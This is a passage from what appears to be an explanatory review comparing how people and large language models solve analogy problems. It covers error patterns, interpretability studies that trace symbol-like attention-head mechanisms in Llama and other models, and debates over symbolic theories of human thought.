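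These counts make people look more inclined to use alternative rules than they were, because the models made many more mistakes. People got about 25 percent of the simplest problems wrong and GPT-4 got about 55 percent wrong. If the samples are representative, answers in the first row made up roughly 9 percent of all human answers and 12 percent of GPT-4's. The main difference is in the second row, where GPT-4 and GPT-3 often applied a rule that the example contradicted, such as adding two letters instead of one or reversing the target. Very few people did. When people misapplied a rule, they mostly used one from a different type of problem.

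Even literal answers aren't a reliable sign of human-like thinking. Stevenson and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their experiment with children, adults and keyboard symbols. If ab becomes acc, for example, gh should become gii, and the literal answer is gcc. No child or adult gave literal answers, but all four models sometimes did, and for GPT-4o and Gemma they were among the most common errors. The problems were shorter than Lewis and Mitchell's and used fewer rules, which may have made the intended rule more obvious to people.

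GPT-4's answers can also follow more inventive rules, as Webb and colleagues found when it used code to subtract letter positions. A person and a program can therefore give the same unusual answer for different reasons.

On the problems that pair words with symbols, Musker and colleagues found that people and models made errors on similar sets of symbols. But GPT-4's types of error were more like people's than Claude 3's were, even though Claude 3 was the one that matched people's accuracy on the clothes and body parts problems.

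### How a model can represent a pattern

Errors are indirect evidence about method, but researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal activity while it solves a problem. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a very simple kind of pattern. (Taylor Webb, who led the GPT-3 study, is one of the authors.) Here is one of their problems:

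```
iac    ilege  iac
ptest  yi     ptest
ks     ixe    ?
```

In each complete row, the first and third items match, so the answer is "ks". This is an ABA pattern. In an ABB pattern, the second item repeats instead. The items are random tokens, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama-3.1-70B solved 95 percent of these problems.

A model like Llama keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers updates that list. Attention heads, small components within each layer, do part of this updating by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies more of the "value" from the tokens whose keys match best. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

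Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the problem in sequence:

```
Early layers     iac   ilege iac     ->  A B A
                 ptest yi    ptest   ->  A B A
Middle layers    A B ?               ->  A
Late layers      A                   ->  ks
```

**Symbol abstraction heads** find matching items in each row. At the second "iac", such a head matches the token with the first "iac". It mainly copies the position of the match (first in the row) rather than the token itself. The result works like a variable, a label such as A that can stand for any token.

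**Symbolic induction heads** use these labels to continue the pattern. Both earlier rows ended in A, so the heads predict that the unfinished row will also end in A.

**Retrieval heads** then turn the label back into a token. In the last row, A stands for "ks", so the model outputs "ks". This works only if the model also keeps track of which token each label stands for.

### Testing the three stages

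To find out whether these heads really cause the answer, the researchers copied internal activity from one problem into another, which is called patching. They designed the two problems so that copying a label and copying a token would have different effects:

```
Problem 1 (ABA)           Problem 2 (ABB)

iac    ilege  iac         ilege  iac    iac
ptest  yi     ptest       yi     ptest  ptest
ks     ixe    ?           ixe    ks     ?
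```

The right answer to both problems is "ks". If a head carries the token "ks", copying its activity from the second problem into the first should change nothing. But if it carries the label, the model should now expect B instead of A, and the second item in the first problem is "ixe". So a switch to "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both problems, is evidence that the head carries the label. The researchers measured the effect like this, where L is the model's raw score for a token before patching and L\* is its score afterward:

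```
effect = [L*(ixe) - L*(ks)] - [L(ixe) - L(ks)]
```

The answers shifted toward "ixe" when the researchers patched early layers at the end of each complete row, and when they patched middle layers at the end of the problem. A different pair of problems, which had the same pattern but with the last two tokens swapped, showed that late layers carried the token itself. These results match the proposed order. Only a small share of the heads had a clear effect.

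In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's heads to cause the same drop. Llama therefore needed the heads with the largest effects to solve the problems.

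The extended version covers 13 downloadable models and adds letter-string and verbal analogies. The researchers found strong evidence for the mechanism in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but less clear evidence in GPT-2, an older family.

This is good evidence that these models do more than repeat familiar combinations of words. But in the pattern problems, the solver only has to notice that two tokens are the same, which is a first-order relation. Matching the teacher's revenge with the sailor's requires working out what caused what, and the study included no stories. Llama-3.1-70B did about as well as students on the classic stories, but it may have used a different method there.

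The labels also weren't completely abstract, since the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter. People's reasoning does too, so the researchers speculate that the brain might also process symbols only approximately.

A model can have these heads and still score badly. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the same three stages in three model families and found the stages working before accuracy was high. With only one example, accuracy was 17 percent, but patching in activity from problems with a different number of examples raised it to 88 percent.

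### The same accuracy from different mechanisms

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that systems can be equally accurate but use different methods. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Once a network solved at least 95 percent of new problems, they replaced its internal label for A with its label for B, or the reverse. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gave the answer the other rule would produce.

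| Different tokens in training | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

All these networks could solve the problems, but changing the label had little effect on those trained with few tokens and only two rules. Li and Webb conclude that the latter networks first relied on simple statistics about the tokens. With much longer training, they developed abstract labels too.

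In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B. Even when every token was restricted in this way, the networks did almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, but the flip rate fell from 98 percent to nearly zero. The researchers then tested the networks with the roles reversed, which is close to what happens in a counterfactual task. Networks trained this way on 100 tokens failed, while those trained on a larger vocabulary still succeeded.

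A network's design mattered much less than the variety of its training data. Even a network with no attention heads had a flip rate of 100 percent. The networks with attention reproduced only part of the mechanism in Llama. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups, and they applied the rule with a different operation. The study doesn't show how much variety a large model would need in order to learn abstract labels for more complicated relations, such as cause.

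### Relations among several tokens

In *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (May 2026), Mazen Kobrosly looked for relations inside Llama models in a different way, by writing prompts with relations among three to six things and examining how the models represented the tokens involved.

The method treats each token's internal numbers as an arrow in space. Three arrows in a given order are either left-handed or right-handed, and swapping two of them reverses the handedness. The idea extends to more arrows in more dimensions. If a model represents a relation as an ordered whole, the tokens in that relation should have the same handedness across many examples. Kobrosly measured this consistency with entropy, which is 0 if the handedness is always the same and 1 if each kind occurs half the time.

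As a control, he scrambled the groups so that the tokens no longer belonged to the same relation. The real groups were more consistent in all three models (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters). The difference in entropy ranged from 0.11 to 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was greatest when the number of arrows in the calculation matched the number of things in the relation. The main figures come from the layers with the clearest results, but the effect remained when he chose the layers using half the prompts and tested them on the other half.

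He then checked whether this structure affects the model's answers. Each of 32 prompts contained a grid of YES and NO entries and had a "corrupt" version with different entries and a different answer. In the two larger models, when he changed the internal arrangement of the corrupt entries to match that of the original ones, the models gave the original answer again. Shifting the entries' average position without changing their arrangement, or adding random noise of the same size, had almost no effect. Using the right arrangement in the wrong order or place worked much less well.

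These controls make it likely that the arrangement carries information the models use. But the study doesn't trace how a model builds the arrangement or uses it later, and Kobrosly doesn't claim to have found a complete circuit. The tasks also don't require a model to match one situation with another, so the results are evidence that models represent relations, which analogy requires, but not that they draw analogies. The smallest model had the largest differences in entropy, so a larger difference doesn't necessarily mean greater ability.

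### What researchers conclude about models and people

Webb, Holyoak and Lu believe that a general ability to reason by analogy can emerge when a model learns to predict a huge amount of human writing. If they are right, failures on unfamiliar problems should often come from missing skills such as counting, and models should contain representations that apply to many different tokens. GPT-4's improvement with code fits the first prediction, and the work on attention heads fits the second. Neither result shows that the models' ability is as general as people's. Difficulty for models also matches difficulty for people much more closely across types of letter-string problem than across individual stories.

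Lewis and Mitchell think that models' performance often depends on how closely a problem resembles their training data, though they allow that models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning. If they are right, scores should drop when only the familiar details change. GPT-4's scores dropped when the gap moved in a digit matrix, and GPT-5.2's dropped when symbols replaced the digits in ARC puzzles. But GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly with a shuffled alphabet, so the drop isn't inevitable. People also reason better about familiar material, but Lewis and Mitchell suggest that people can often overcome this by monitoring their own thinking.

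The two views are partly compatible. Li and Webb's networks developed abstract labels or relied on statistics depending on their training, and some switched from one to the other. A large model could do both at once, using abstract methods for patterns that appeared in many forms in its training data and shortcuts for the rest.

Musker and colleagues focus more on what models can teach us about people. They distinguish a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows one way to produce an ability, from a "how-actually" explanation, which describes how people do it. A how-actually model should respond to changes in a problem as people do. The models they tested did not, since reordered rows and meaningless words lowered their performance much more than that of students. But the models' successes matter for psychology, because no existing theory explains how people find the relevant property of a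 rich concept like "dog". If a network with no built-in machinery for analogy can do this, theories that propose such machinery need stronger evidence. However, the networks need far more language than a child hears, so they are a poor guide to how people learn analogy.

Researchers also disagree about what the models imply for the older theory that human thought works by manipulating symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks now combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly, abilities that researchers had treated as evidence for symbols in the mind. In their view, this weakens the case that human thought is symbolic. Yang and colleagues see their results as partial support for the older theory, because the networks seem to have succeeded by developing a form of symbol processing. Webb is an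 author of both papers, and both claims can be true. People's abilities alone may not prove that they use symbols, even if networks with similar abilities turn out to contain something like symbols.
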